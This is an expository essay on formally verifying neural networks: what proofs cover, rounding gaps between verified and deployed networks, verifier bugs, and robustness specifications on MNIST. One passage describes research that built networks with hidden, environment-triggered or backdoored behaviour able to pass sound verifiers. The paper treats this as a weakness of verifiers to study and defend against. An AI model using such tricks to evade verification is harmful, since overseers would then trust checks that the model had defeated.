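# Formal models in the verification of learned systems: what a proof covers and what it leaves out

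## What a formal verification of a learned system proves

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. A computer program usually does most of the proving. Chip designers routinely use the method, and software engineers use it to find bugs and security holes. Researchers have since applied it to learned systems, mostly neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Proof is attractive because it can cover every input in a set, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tried.

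A proof has to be about a mathematical object. A car with a camera and a neural network is not one, so somebody has to choose an object to stand for the network, and often others for the car, the road and the camera. These stand-ins are called formal models. The intended property is what people want to be true of the real car, stated in ordinary words. The specification is the formal statement about the model that the proof establishes, and it can be true even when the intended property is false.

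### What a network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. If it sorts photographs, the input might be the brightness of each pixel and the output one score per category, with the highest score as the answer. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) build such networks from layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers (the weights), adds another list of numbers (the biases), and applies a simple function, the activation, to every entry of the result. A common activation is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The output of one layer is the input of the next. Training sets the weights and biases. Once training stops, the network is a fixed function f, and a person with enough time could calculate f(x) by hand.

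Two of Bollig's examples are small enough for that. One network computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the network computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. The other network has the same shape but weights like 0.33, −0.1 and 1.03, and it is much less obvious what it computes. Bollig gives three of its outputs: 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Each is within 0.21 of the larger input, but these samples don't reveal the bigger errors on other inputs. For (10, 0) the network outputs 10.853, which is off by 0.85, and for (100, 0) the error is almost 8.

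### Proving something for every input in a region

The standard verification problem has the form

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

Here X is the input region, the set of inputs that the claim covers, and ψ is a condition on the output that may also involve the input. Together, X and ψ make up the specification. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the statement or find a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ fails. For Bollig's opaque network, someone might specify that the output lies within 0.25 of the larger input whenever both inputs are between 0 and 100. All three samples satisfy this specification, but (10, 0) is a counterexample.

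Now for a proof that succeeds. Take the network f(x) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), let x₁ range over [1, 2] and x₂ over [0, 0.5], and ask whether the output is always positive. The region contains infinitely many points, so trying them all is hopeless. Interval arithmetic pushes the whole region through the network at once:

- ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so ReLU(x₁) lies between ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(2) = 2.
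- In the same way, ReLU(x₂) lies between 0 and 0.5.
- The difference is smallest when the first term is as small as possible and the second as large as possible, which gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It is largest at 2 − 0 = 2.

So f(x) lies in [0.5, 2] for every x in the region, which proves that it is positive there. Many verifiers for large networks use a more refined version of this method, bounding the values layer by layer.

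The bounds came out exact here because each input occurs only once, which is not usually the case. The same method, over the same region, gives looser bounds for the network that computes the larger input. The term x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.5, 2], ReLU(x₂) in [0, 0.5], and ReLU(−x₂) is 0, so the method bounds the sum by [0.5, 2.5]. The true range is [1, 2]. The method reached 0.5 by letting x₂ be 0.5 in one term and 0 in another, which is impossible for any actual input. It has replaced the network with an over-approximation, a model that allows everything the real object can do and possibly more.

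Suppose the specification asks for an output above 0.9. The network meets it, but the interval calculation can't prove this, and no real input produces the output of 0.5 that seems to refute it. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to check whether the apparent counterexample can happen in the actual system and, if it can't, refine the model and try again. Here it is enough to cut the range of x₂ into six equal slices and calculate the bounds for each one separately. Within a slice, the two copies of x₂ can differ by at most 0.5/6, or about 0.083, so the lower bound on the output is about 0.917 in every slice.

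A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the model it analyses, and complete if it can prove every true specification. Interval arithmetic is sound but not complete, because no finite number of slices lets it prove that the output above is at least 1. Examining the signs of the ReLU inputs does prove it. Over this region, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ are never negative and −x₂ is never positive, so the ReLUs can be eliminated and the network reduces to (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, which lies in [1, 2]. Checking every combination of signs in this way is complete for networks made of ReLUs and conditions that a finite set of linear inequalities can express. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, and Bollig warns that networks can have millions of parameters. Many verifiers therefore use over-approximation, which is faster but fails to prove some true specifications.

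### When a result about a model carries over

A "for all" result proved for an over-approximation carries over to the real object. Let R be the set of everything the real object can do and M the set of everything the model allows. If R is contained in M and every member of M satisfies the condition, then every member of R does too. Containment is the only requirement on the model, which can be crude and allow a lot of behaviour that never occurs. A failure in the model doesn't necessarily carry over, because the failing behaviour may be outside R.

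If the real object can do something that the model leaves out, even a rigorous proof about the model doesn't guarantee how the object will behave. The output of the network above was proved positive for x₂ between 0 and 0.5. If x₂ comes from a sensor and the sensor one day delivers 3, then f(1, 3) = 1 − 3 = −2. The proof is still correct, but it didn't cover that input.

A proof about a learned system depends on a model of its surroundings as well as a model of the network. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as checking whether a model S of the system, running in a model E of its environment, satisfies a property Φ. In the field's older successes, such as device drivers, E was normally an over-approximation, which worked because the boundary between the system and its environment was sharp. For a self-driving car in rush-hour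 traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list the variables that E should contain. A very permissive E is also likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that the verification becomes useless. If the model lets every other driver do anything physically possible, one of them can always swerve into the car, and no controller is safe. The modeller therefore has to rule out some behaviour, and may be wrong about what real drivers will do.

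### The argument over what program proofs prove

Computer scientists argued about what a program proof establishes long before anyone tried to verify a neural network. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) traces such proofs to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each showed how to prove a small program correct. By the 1980s the US Defense Department was spending millions on the technique, and critics began to ask what it was getting for the money.

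Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, opens with a false alarm. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large missile attack on the United States. Its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. Smith writes that common sense prevailed, though the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* notes that other accounts mention panic. The radar was working, and it had detected a large object coming over the horizon where a Soviet attack would have appeared, but its designers had not thought of the moon.

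Smith thought a proof of correctness would not have helped, because designers write both the specification and the program from the same conception of the world. The proof shows that any system that obeys the program satisfies the specification. If the conception leaves out the moon, so do both documents, and the proof can still succeed. Smith considered it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call this correctness and proposed "relative consistency" instead, since the proof only establishes that two formal descriptions are compatible. About the relation between the model and the world, Smith wrote, "we have no theory". Simulation doesn't test that relation either, because a simulator is built from the same model.

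Smith also showed that a specification can fail to capture the intended property even when the model of the world is correct. In one example, a program is meant to factor a number C, and the specification requires it to return A and B with A × B = C. A program that always returns 1 and C provably meets this specification. If the specification also says that neither A nor B may be 1, the program may still return −1 and −14 for 14. One has to look for such gaps between the specification and the intended property separately from errors in the model, which here is only arithmetic.

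Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer made a more sweeping claim in *Program verification*, published in the *Communications of the ACM* in 1988. He argued that deductive proof applies to algorithms, which are logical structures, but not to programs running on machines, which are causal. On this view, a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". The reaction was furious, and Rapaport's bibliography *Can Programs Be Verified?* lists fourteen letters to the journal in 1989 alone. The angriest, *Editorial Process Verification*, came from ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). It called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had promised something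 very like it. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to causal systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but isn't conclusive.

The two sides disagreed less than their abusive exchanges suggested. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Jon Barwise's 1989 column for mathematicians, reviewed the more thoughtful replies to Fetzer and found that none defended certainty about physical machines. Bevier, Smith and Young described verification as a science that makes highly accurate predictions about running programs. They added that anyone who denies any link between a physical logic gate and its Boolean function would also have to give up mathematical models in physics. Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

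Barwise diagnosed a "Fallacy of Identification", in which people move from a mathematical model to the thing it models and forget that they have done so. A letter to the column then gave Barwise's own quotation of Hoare as an example. Hoare's best-known sentence says that all the consequences of running a program "in any given environment" can in principle be deduced from its text, and Barwise had left out those four words. Barwise replied that an ellipsis had been lost, and that restoring the words settles nothing because "environment" can mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

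People still disagreed over how much the gap matters. Barwise thought it depends on what one is modelling. Models of computers are in "above average shape", because people built the machines and understand them. Models of users and surroundings are far worse, and many of the bugs that reach the public come from situations the designers failed to anticipate. That seems right, and it is a problem for systems built to deal with streets and people.

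Peter Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, disputed Smith's premise that every abstraction does some "violence" to its subject, arguing that calling a jacket red without mentioning its size distorts nothing. He also showed how to protect a proof from broken hardware by proving "either the hardware has failed or P holds" instead of P. His 2019 post *Fetzer* offers a short refutation based on a specification logically equivalent to "true", which every program satisfies with certainty on any machine.

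That refutation works logically, but it relies on a specification that no state of the world could violate, and such a specification carries no information about the world. The jacket is a better objection, and over-approximation makes it precise. A model that permits every possible value of a detail omits the detail without becoming false. So Smith went too far in treating all abstraction as distortion, but a narrower point still holds. The claim that a model allows everything a physical system can do is a claim about that system, and people have to support it with measurement, engineering knowledge and experience. Ladkin concedes something similar about requirements. The hardware trick has no counterpart for them, and in cases like the missile warning there may be no exact way to establish that the formal requirement matches what people wanted.

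### What learning changes

Neural networks are in one respect easier to handle than the programs of the 1980s, because a trained network's weights define a function directly, with no programming language to interpret. *Meanings as programs* (2025) proposes dropping the distinction between a program and its mathematical meaning for ordinary software. A trained network already comes close to having no such distinction, and the remaining gap comes mostly from how chips round numbers.

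The problem lies in the specification. In Smith's factoring example, the specification was flawed, but it was a second description of the task, written without looking at the program. A proof that compares two independent descriptions can catch a mistake in either. Many learned systems have no second description. Seshia (2021) asks in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, "How do you specify 'a car'?" Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a car. Bollig makes the same point about cats and dogs, and remarks that if anyone could write such a definition, the network would probably be unnecessary. Instead of a definition, people have a large set of labelled examples, which they have normally used to train the network.

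One response is to prove something weaker that can be stated formally. The most studied property is robustness. In the definition that Meng and colleagues use, an input within a distance Δ of a given input must receive the same label. This is a real guarantee against small manipulations of an image. It isn't a guarantee of being right, though: a network that answers "car" to every picture satisfies it perfectly, for every Δ. (Fairness and monotonicity are among the other properties that people verify.)

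Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying what the whole vehicle must do, rather than specifying the part that recognises cars. For instance, the vehicle must always keep more than a minimum distance from any other object. This requirement is easy to write down and doesn't refer to pixels or labels. They illustrate the idea with an automatic emergency braking system, in which a network looks for obstacles and a controller brakes. The researchers first replaced the network with a simpler function and analysed the system as a whole, then used the results to guide their search for errors in the real network, a standard image classifier. They found some misclassifications that made no difference to the car's safety and one that was a real hazard. This was a search for failures in a simulator, not a proof, but it distinguished the hazardous error from the harmless ones. A test of the classifier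 alone would have counted them all alike.

The drawback is that the specification now refers to distances between physical objects, so the proof needs a model of those objects. The hard part is now modelling traffic, brakes and a camera, rather than defining a car. This is probably an improvement, because engineers know a great deal about brakes. But the proof now depends more on the relation between the model and the world, which Smith said nobody had a theory of.

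Suppose somebody wants to prove that the braking system never lets the car come within two metres of an obstacle. They have to decide whether f is the trained weights with exact arithmetic or the program that the car's computer actually runs. They also have to decide which inputs or starting situations count, and whether those include fog or a cyclist at night. The property itself needs revising, because a car already parked in a tight garage violates it. The proof also needs equations for how the car slows down on dry roads, and perhaps on ice, and some assumption about what other drivers may do. The network's input comes from a camera, and since nobody can write an exact formula from a street scene to an array of pixels, the proof has to use a simpler model of the camera. If the network is too large for the verifier, they may want to substitute a smaller one, and then they have to ask how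 far the two can differ.

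## Choosing which version of the network to verify

The network in a braking system exists in several versions. Engineers train it in a library such as PyTorch, which normally stores each weight as a 32-bit number. They then convert it to an exchange format, usually ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), whose files list the operations and the weights. Another program turns that file into machine instructions for a chip in the car, sometimes after replacing the weights with small integers. These versions compute slightly different functions. Most verifiers read the ONNX file and treat its arithmetic as exact.

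*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes an implementation gap between the network that a verifier analyses and the one that runs. According to the paper, most publications on verification rest on the unstated assumption that a guarantee for the first network extends to the second. Someone planning a proof can instead choose deliberately among five main versions of the network.

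| Version | What a proof covers | What it costs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function over the real numbers | The trained weights, with every sum and product exact | The least | Early design work, and networks that meet the requirement with plenty of room to spare |
| Exported graph | The operations in one file, given an agreed meaning for each | Little more, plus the work of checking the conversion | The deployed program comes from the same file |
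| Floating-point program with a fixed order of operations | Every rounding step of one particular program | A great deal; current tools manage only small networks | Small networks on microcontrollers, and requirements that a network only just meets |
| Integer (quantised) network | The exact results of the integer program | Different solvers, and possibly some accuracy | The team can still choose the number format |
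| Program on its actual hardware | The compiled code, its libraries and the chip, as far as someone has modelled them | The most, and part of the argument has to rest on testing | A failure could kill people, and one organisation controls the whole system |

### Rounding and the order of operations

A floating-point number is written in a binary version of scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, and double precision keeps 53. After each operation, the machine rounds the result to a nearby number it can store.

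The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is exactly 1, but single precision gives 0 when the machine works from left to right. Just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216), single precision can store only even numbers, so the machine rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216 before subtracting. Double precision can store 16,777,217 and gives 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the machine does the subtraction first, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 needs no rounding.

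Rounding errors are normally far smaller than this, but a tiny one can still break a property that holds over the real numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, an activation that computes x/(1 + |x|). Over the reals, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In single precision it goes down between 15 and roughly 15.0000029:

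- For x = 15, the result is 15/16, or exactly 0.9375.
- For the larger x, adding 1 gives about 16.0000029, which lies halfway between two storable numbers. The machine rounds it up to about 16.0000038.
- The denominator is now slightly too big, and the quotient comes out at about 0.93749994.

A verifier that works over the reals can correctly prove that SoftSign never decreases, and the C program will still violate the property.

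Every neuron adds up many products, so the order of addition matters throughout a network, and an ONNX file doesn't fix that order. Cordeiro and colleagues list several reasons why the order varies in practice. Processors split a long sum among parallel units. Depending on the workload, runtime software picks one of several algorithms for a convolution (the operation that slides a small filter across an image). It may also fuse neighbouring layers to save time. Mathematical libraries also differ in how they round functions such as the exponential. The same file can therefore give different outputs on two machines, or on one machine at different times.

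### What an exported file leaves open

Besides rounding, versions can differ because ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of what each operation does. In 2024, Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation described the convolution operator in a single sentence, which said that it takes an input and a filter and computes the output. For other details, the documentation refers readers to libraries such as PyTorch. Developers of verifiers and runtimes have to fill in the rest, and they may do so differently.

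*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) collects the mistakes that happen at such boundaries: the wrong padding at the edge of an image, the wrong number type, a preprocessing step that one version includes and the other leaves out. Many produce no error message. Suppose a network sorts images into three categories and processes three images at a time. The program should add one bias per category, but if it adds one per image instead, the dimensions still fit and the output looks plausible. A verifier can then rigorously prove a robustness property of the wrong network.

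The field has begun to make its file formats stricter. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition introduced a new version of VNN-LIB, its specification language, and aims to switch to it fully in 2027. Unlike the old version, which tools could still fall back on in 2026, the new one has a formal grammar and strict types. This defines the property precisely but not the network, which is still supplied as an ONNX file. An ONNX working group is drafting a stricter profile for safety-related systems.

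### The deployed verification problem

George and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity that soundness for the exact network doesn't imply soundness for the deployed one. It rests on separating two problems. Let f(x) be the exact output, and let D(x) be the set of outputs that the deployed program can produce for the input x. D(x) can have several members, because the order of operations may change from run to run. The theoretical verification problem asks whether

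for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

The deployed verification problem asks whether

for every x in X and every y in D(x), ψ(y) holds.

A verifier can solve the theoretical problem correctly and still be wrong about the deployed one. For example, a verifier that uses double-precision interval arithmetic, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, obtains [1, 1] for the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. This correctly proves that the exact result is above 0.5, but the single-precision program returns 0. For the proof to apply to the program, the interval would have to contain every value in D(x), and it contains only f(x).

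Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity exploited this difference to design networks with hidden behaviour that appears only in a particular computing environment. For example, a two-class classifier could swap the classes there and behave normally elsewhere. They report that such networks provably mislead every sound verifier that they know of. A verifier can fail in this way even if it has no bugs and analyses the exact function correctly.

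The researchers designed these networks to mislead, so their result shows that such a network can pass verification, but not how often ordinary training would produce one.

### When the verifier itself is wrong

A verifier can also be wrong about the exact function. Many complete verifiers translate the problem into a set of inequalities and pass it to a general optimisation solver, which calculates in floating point. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) constructed networks that violated a property, but MIPVerify, a well-known complete verifier, reported the property as proved with each of the three solvers they tried. They also showed that a network with a backdoor, hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger, could pass verification. A very small change to the weights defended against this attack, but the researchers expected that others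 were possible.

Ordinary networks can have the same problem. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained small image classifiers in a standard way and dimmed real images until MIPVerify only just certified them as robust. They then searched within the certified distance for an altered image that would change the label in practice. They found such an image in 82 of 320 cases, across two datasets and five ways of running the convolutions in PyTorch. The number of failures depended heavily on the implementation. A fast algorithm called Winograd failed in 32 of 64 cases, and matrix multiplication on a graphics chip failed in 8 of 64.

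Rounding errors in both the solver and the deployed programs contributed to these failures. Jia and Rinard chose images on the edge of what the verifier would certify, so 82 in 320 is not an error rate for everyday images.

Programming mistakes can also produce false proofs. Developers usually catch these mistakes when a second tool finds a counterexample, so they can miss them when counterexamples are hard to find. At the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in one benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers later traced the result to a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests for such errors using 26 networks and 206 properties known to be false, each with a counterexample that standard searches struggle to find. Any tool that reports one of these properties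 as proved is wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in three leading verifiers: Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included networks of this kind. A clean result on them is reassuring, but it tests the program only on small classifiers, and people will use it on other networks.

Even checking a counterexample requires deciding which version of the network is the real one. A wrong verdict in the competition loses a tool 150 points and a right one earns it 10, so the judges need a firm rule. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could earn points for proving a property and another for refuting it. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and one fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software calculates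 the output. If that output misses the violation condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the judges don't penalise tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but that they still depend on the software.

Some verifiers can write out their proofs for a separate, much simpler program to check. Marabou does this, although its built-in checker also uses floating-point arithmetic. Other researchers have written a checker that uses exact arithmetic, but it is slower. A good checker removes the need to trust the verifier, but the proof it checks may still be about the network in exact arithmetic rather than the network as deployed.

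### Ways to narrow the gap

The easiest remedy is to prove a stronger bound than the requirement. Suppose the deployed output must be at least c, and no member of D(x) differs from f(x) by more than E for any x in the input region. A proof that f(x) ≥ c + E throughout the region then guarantees that the deployed output is at least c. For the small network ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) from earlier, interval arithmetic put the exact output between 0.5 and 2. ReLU involves no rounding, and a single-precision subtraction with a result in that range is off by at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, so the deployed output stays positive by a wide margin.

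Rounding error needs more care in larger networks. When a machine adds n numbers in single precision, in any order, the error is at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the bound is about 0.006. Later layers can magnify the error, so a bound for the whole network has to account for every layer.

E must be a proven bound on the rounding error. Jia and Rinard consider verifying robustness to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and then claiming only 0.09999. Nobody has shown that the difference covers the rounding error, so the weaker claim is not guaranteed either. Some verifiers do calculate rigorous bounds on rounding error, but for one way of running the network, and switching to the Winograd algorithm or to a lower-precision chip can invalidate them. People who use this remedy must therefore trust that the deployed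 program uses the algorithm for which E was calculated.

Over-approximation sometimes provides an unintended safety margin. The verifier CROWN, which uses loose bounds, certified 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original images of handwritten digits but none of the dimmed ones that MIPVerify got wrong. Jia and Rinard could still defeat CROWN by designing the network themselves.

**Fixing the order of operations** reduces D(x) to a single output, which gives the proof a definite subject. It requires switching off some optimisations that make networks fast, which not every runtime allows. Cordeiro and colleagues note that PyTorch and Keras offer ways to fix the choice of algorithm, while ONNX Runtime does not. The verifier also has to model the same order, or the program's output will differ from the verifier's model in the same way every time. Zombori and colleagues suspected that an attacker could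 exploit any fixed order that the verifier ignores. The proof also still depends on trusting the compiler, which may rearrange the arithmetic again.

**Verifying the code** deals with rounding directly. Once a tool has translated a network into plain C, programmers can check it with the general-purpose verifiers they already use on device drivers. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on 912 problems with known answers, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes of processor time per problem, the verifiers on average got 11% right and 3% wrong, and reached no verdict on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also gave 121 incorrect ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts, mostly on the smallest problems, and no incorrect ones.

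By comparison, verifiers that assume exact arithmetic can handle more than a million neurons for some properties. Progress in verifying C code has been uneven. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 of the problems but got ten wrong, and its 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

The same study also found that a violation in the exact network may never occur in the program. Manino and colleagues translated 208 competition problems with known counterexamples into C, and in two of them, none of the recorded counterexamples still worked. Code-level verification still assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly, and often the mathematical library as well, because the C language leaves the exact results of functions such as the exponential to the implementer.

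**Integer arithmetic** avoids the ordering problem because integer addition is exact in any order, as long as nothing overflows. Fixed-point numbers share this property because each is an integer multiplied by a fixed scale, such as 1/256. Jia and Rinard describe a related method for chips that only do floating-point arithmetic. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, then the exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the floating-point error in the computed sum is less than half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. For example, when s₀ and s₁ are both 1/16, the products are multiples of 1/256, and rounding removes any error below about 0.002.

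Quantisation changes the network, so an earlier proof about the original doesn't apply to the new one, and the team has to measure accuracy again. Integer networks also need other verification methods, such as integer programming, and Jia and Rinard found in 2020 that researchers had studied these methods much less. A proof still depends on the arithmetic not overflowing and on the program rescaling values between layers exactly as the model does.

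TorchLean tries to keep all versions of the network within one formal system. It runs in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. The user defines a network once, as a graph of operations, and can then interpret the graph with real numbers, single-precision numbers or intervals. Theorems proved in Lean can connect these interpretations. For example, George and colleagues wrote a bit-by-bit model of single-precision arithmetic and proved that its basic operations return the exact result, correctly rounded, provided nothing overflows.

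TorchLean is unusually explicit about where its proofs stop. Lean's kernel does not check code for graphics chips, the chip makers' libraries or Lean's own fast floating-point numbers, and TorchLean lists their agreement with the formal definitions as an assumption. On 30 standard problems with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the Lean checker confirmed 6 properties, while an outside tool produced bounds for 13. Even those 6 depend on the fast floating-point numbers, because the checker used them to recalculate the bounds. The fully rigorous bit-by-bit model is slow. With it, one stage of a search for a safe controller took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 or so seconds it took in PyTorch.

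None of these methods can prove a statement about a physical chip. Fetzer's objection about causal systems still applies to the chip, and engineers have to answer it with testing and knowledge of how chips fail.

### Whether the gap matters without an adversary

Rounding is probably a minor danger in most cases for a network that a team trained itself. Jia and Rinard's search succeeded every time the remaining margin between the scores was below about 0.0000008, and the largest margin it overcame was 0.00032. So a network that passes its specification by 0.1 is unlikely to fail because of the order in which a chip adds numbers.

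Verification often removes the margin. Reporting the largest disturbance for which a proof succeeds leaves no margin beyond that point. A complete verifier makes the problem worse because it can certify right up to the boundary.

Conversion mistakes deserve more attention from an ordinary team than rounding does. A wrong padding rule or a missing preprocessing step can accidentally change outputs by any amount. Running the trained network and the deployed program on the same few thousand inputs is an easy way to expose many of these errors, although it proves nothing about the inputs in between. Numerical errors have also done great harm in conventional software. Manino and colleagues trace the loss of a $370 million rocket, and the deaths of soldiers after an air-defence missile failed, to errors in converting between number types.

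A proof about the real-valued function offers little protection when the weights come from somebody else. A regulator or car maker that accepts a supplier's network because a verifier approved it is in the position that Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity exploited. It would need a proof about the program that will run, or at least the right to retrain or quantise the network before verifying it.

An integer network looks like the best choice for the braking system if the team can make that choice early enough. Otherwise, the practical option is to verify the exact function with a calculated allowance for rounding, freeze the software that runs it, and repeat the analysis whenever the chip or a library changes.

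## Deciding which inputs the guarantee covers

The braking system should work on every image of an obstacle its camera might produce. Nobody can define that set of images, for the same reason that nobody can define a car in pixels, but verification requires a definite input region. Researchers therefore usually start from an image whose label they know and define the region as all images close to it.

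### Balls around known examples

Closeness requires a measure of distance between images, and two are common. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel. The l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), where 0 is black and 1 is white.

- Brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an l∞ distance of 0.1 and an l2 distance of √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2.
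- Brightening only the first pixel by 0.2 gives a distance of 0.2 on both measures.

The ball of radius ε around an image x₀ is the set of all images within distance ε of it. The l∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains the first altered image but not the second, while the l2 ball of radius 0.2 contains both. Most verification work uses l∞ because its ball is a separate range for each pixel, which interval arithmetic can use directly. The specification, robustness over the ball, requires every image in the ball to get the same label as x₀. It doesn't refer to what the images show, so it matches the intended property only if every image in the ball deserves that label.

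The balls in current use are small. Image files usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so researchers write radii as fractions of 255. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues describe networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. One network labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove the correct label throughout the ball of radius 2/255 for 66.0% of test images. For a similar network trained for radius 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

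### A correct proof of the wrong claim

Much larger radii are possible for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and researchers had come to regard robustness there as nearly solved. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) checked whether images within those radii still had the same true label. They looked for small changes that alter an image's true label but not the network's answer, the reverse of the usual adversarial example.

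The researchers generated candidates automatically from 100 random test images. For each, a program searched the training images of other digits for a close match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moved the original towards that match as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit on changes to each pixel. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. For 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, all the labellers who saw the digit gave the same answer.

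At l∞ radius 0.4, at least 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the hand-made ones. The researchers then tested a network that others had certified at this radius for 87% of the MNIST test images. It agreed with the labellers on about 60% of the automatic images (the paper gives both 60% and 63%) and 12% of the hand-made ones, which is roughly what guessing among ten digits would achieve.

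Tramèr and colleagues found no error in the proof. The network gave the original label throughout the certified balls, as the specification required, but that label was wrong wherever the digit had changed. The 12% comes from images that someone drew to change the digit, so it isn't an error rate for typical images in a ball. But the certificate was supposed to cover every image in the ball, including these.

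A bound of 0.4 is too large because a black background pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white stroke can fall to 0.6, which is enough to fade an old stroke and sketch a new one. At 0.5 the specification would contradict itself, because a uniformly grey image lies within 0.5 of every image and would have to be given every label at once.

Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. Among the radius-0.4 images that people had relabelled, an ordinary network matched the new label 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a model designed to be robust, matched it 8% of the time.

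An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), explains how this can happen. It considers a classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white, with a cut-off of 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so small changes rarely cross the cut-off, and the classifier is very robust. But a 1 and a 4 can become identical after this step if the strokes that distinguish them are faint.

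In the second example, a classifier must tell whether a point with 500 coordinates lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a larger one of radius 1.3. A classifier that ignores ten of the coordinates still scores nearly 100% on test data. But if an inner point is moved to the outer sphere by changing only the ignored coordinates, the classifier's answer stays the same and is now wrong. The classifier can also mistake an outer point for an inner one when some of the point's length is shifted into the ignored coordinates. The standard search for adversarial examples finds only the second failure.

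Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because test sets are as tidy as training sets. In a toy task from Tramèr and colleagues, the true label is the sign of one number, which is always 1/2 or −1/2. A second number is 1 or −1, and in the tidied data it nearly always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that reads only the second number is almost perfectly accurate on this data, even if an attacker can change each number by up to 0.99. Yet a change of slightly more than 0.5 to the first number reverses the true label. In MNIST, the count of bright pixels similarly helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

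### Why a better distance is hard to find

A distance that reflects what people see might fix this. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance d aligned with human labels if, for every image x, every image with the same label as x is closer to x than every image with a different label. The l∞ distance is badly misaligned. For example, when a vertical stroke moves one pixel to the right, a row of pixels that crosses it changes from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0). The digit is the same, but the l∞ distance between the two images is 1, the largest possible.

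They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Suppose d is aligned, and pick one example of each digit, a₀ to a₉. Take any new image x whose true label is y. The example with label y shares its label with x and the other nine don't, so by the definition

d(x, a_y) < d(x, a_j) for every j ≠ y.

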